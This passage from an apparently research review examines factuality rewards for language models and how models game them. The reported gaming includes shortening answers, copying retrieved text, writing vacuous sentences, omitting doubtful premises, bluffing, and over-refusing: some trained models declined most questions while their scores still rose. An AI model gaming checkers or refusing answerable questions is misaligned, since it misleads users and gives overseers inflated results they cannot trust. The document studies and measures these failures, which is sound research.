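The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. FaithMed beat the answer reward by an average of 5.8 points. (The paper's introduction gives 10.8, but its results support 5.8.) Giving credit to individual steps was important, since accuracy was only 41.5% and 56.8% when the same criteria produced one score for the whole attempt.

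Process scores rose by about 15 points on average. For the larger model, the appraisal score rose from 26.1 to 48.5 and the assessment score from 9.0 to 19.1. Some increase was inevitable because training rewarded the same criteria. The accuracy gains are better evidence, because a model can't raise its accuracy just by sounding careful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria "without fully eliminating unsupported claims".

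### Rewards for admitting uncertainty

A reward can also encourage a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Let *c*, *a* and *w* be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. A model with a chance *p* of being right expects more from answering than from abstaining if

$$p > \frac{a - w}{c - w}$$

With an ordinary answer reward (*c* = 1, *a* = *w* = 0), answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right, which explains why abstention disappeared in *TruthRL*. *TruthRL* also tests a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. With this reward, the model kept abstaining at a meaningful rate.

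KnowRL sets the threshold at two thirds, with rewards of 2, 1 and −1. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce it in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* When they used the learning rate in the released code, or skipped a first stage of training on examples, the model ended up refusing to answer. The released model didn't collapse this way, but it declined most questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its score still rose because the metric leaves out refusals.

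*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how well the model's attempts at a question agree with each other. This beat a fixed three-way reward on only 17 of 31 datasets.

These rewards score whole answers, so they provide little feedback on individual premises. On the Florida question, attempt 2 would receive full marks under all of them, and none would reward a model for saying it was unsure of its Texas figure.

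### How models game factuality rewards

Models rewarded only for precision learn to give short answers with little detail, because making fewer claims is the simplest way to make fewer false ones. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that an answer with one correct fact is much easier to produce than an answer with fifty, although both would get a perfect score for precision.

Copying is another shortcut. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a Qwen model for the share of its answer sentences that the retrieved passages supported. The table shows the results on one set of questions. A vacuous sentence is one that the question alone supports, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

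| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a limit on change from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

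Each defence blocked one shortcut but opened another, and each time the reward rose while correct answers fell. Pham and colleagues then gave credit only to sentences that the model wrote itself, that added information beyond the question and that the passages supported. Across four models and five sets of questions, this reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38%, with 46% more supported sentences. Copying, vacuous sentences and refusals did not increase. But the models also refused less often when the passages did not contain the answer, even though refusing would have been better.

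These experiments concern answers. Reasoning differs because a chain of thought should copy given premises accurately, so banning copying would be a mistake. The danger is that a model restates safe premises and neglects the doubtful ones on which the answer depends.

Amatya and colleagues found a related weakness in the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which also includes terms for detail and relevance. A true but irrelevant claim still raises the reward, because the relevance term has little weight. After training, 36% of the model's biographies contained such filler. The share was 36% to 46% for all the methods that gave long answers, so this doesn't show that the model had learned to exploit the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds rewards for general quality and format and a penalty for length, which should limit padding but may also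 discourage a model from stating all its premises.

Leaving out a premise may be the hardest trick to detect. Under Li and Ng's reward, attempt 2 earns 1⅓. If the model deleted only the sentence with the false Texas figure, it would earn 2, even if it still relied on the figure. FaithRL could create a similar incentive. It used 231 tokens per attempt when training Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 1,805 when only the answer was rewarded. Reusing the beginnings of attempts accounts for some of the reduction, and less padding probably accounts for more, but shorter reasoning also gives a checker fewer premises to examine.

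| What earns the reward | Effect on the false Texas figure in attempt 2 | Cheap ways to score higher |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | Encourages it | Guess, or reason from anything that works |
| Support from a source | Discourages it if the source is right | Copy, restate, write less, omit doubtful premises |
| Agreement with other attempts | Encourages it if most attempts repeat it | Repeat the same mistake |
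| Careful use of evidence | Discourages it if the model looks it up | Write sentences that sound careful |
| Admitting uncertainty | Encourages it, since the answer is right | Refuse |

A reward can directly encourage bluffing. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines a case where a model is rewarded for declaring that a conclusion follows, even if it gives no proof and the conclusion doesn't follow, while the honest alternative succeeds only some of the time. A checker that passes any premise it can't refute would create much the same incentive.

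### Testing with a different checker

A model trained against one checker may learn that checker's mistakes instead of learning to write supported sentences. Nie and colleagues replaced FaithRL's checker, HHEM-2.1, with Qwen3-8B, a larger general-purpose model, and left the rest unchanged. Training with the specialised HHEM-2.1 had helped, but training with Qwen3-8B lowered the share of supported answers from 90.1% to 83.4% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 81.3% to 76.1% for Qwen3-0.6B.

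The best way to avoid being misled is to measure results with a checker that played no part in training. FaithRL partly meets this standard. Qwen3-32B, which had no role in the training, judged the reasoning behind correct answers about news articles. The share of sentences it marked as unsupported fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the DeepSeek model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B, although padding the reasoning with true sentences would also lower these percentages.

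Pham and colleagues trained against one checker and measured the results with three others, including a model from a different family. One of the three found fewer unsupported sentences in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and another did in 19. Human annotators, who are harder to fool in the same way, found that the passages failed to support 24.8% of the trained Llama model's sentences, down from 33.2%. This is good evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy the checker used in training.

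In an independent reproduction, Amatya and colleagues trained the same Llama model with five published methods for improving factuality and found no substantial gain from any of them on a common set of tests. One method had the highest precision on biographies because its answers contained an average of only 0.4 supported claims. The researchers ran each method once, some with much less computation than in the original work, so the methods may do better at full scale. The choice of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. Checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points.

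Even a new checker tests only whether the passages support a claim if it reads the same passages, as it did in the FaithRL experiments and those by Pham and colleagues. TruthfulQA comes closer to testing truth, because the model must answer without a supplied text, and the results there are mixed. FaithRL raised the DeepSeek model's score from 34.6% to 39.7%, while an answer reward left it at 33.3%. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, however, Li and Ng's method scored 0.9 and 5.4 points lower than the answer reward on two of the three models and 0.9 points higher on the third.
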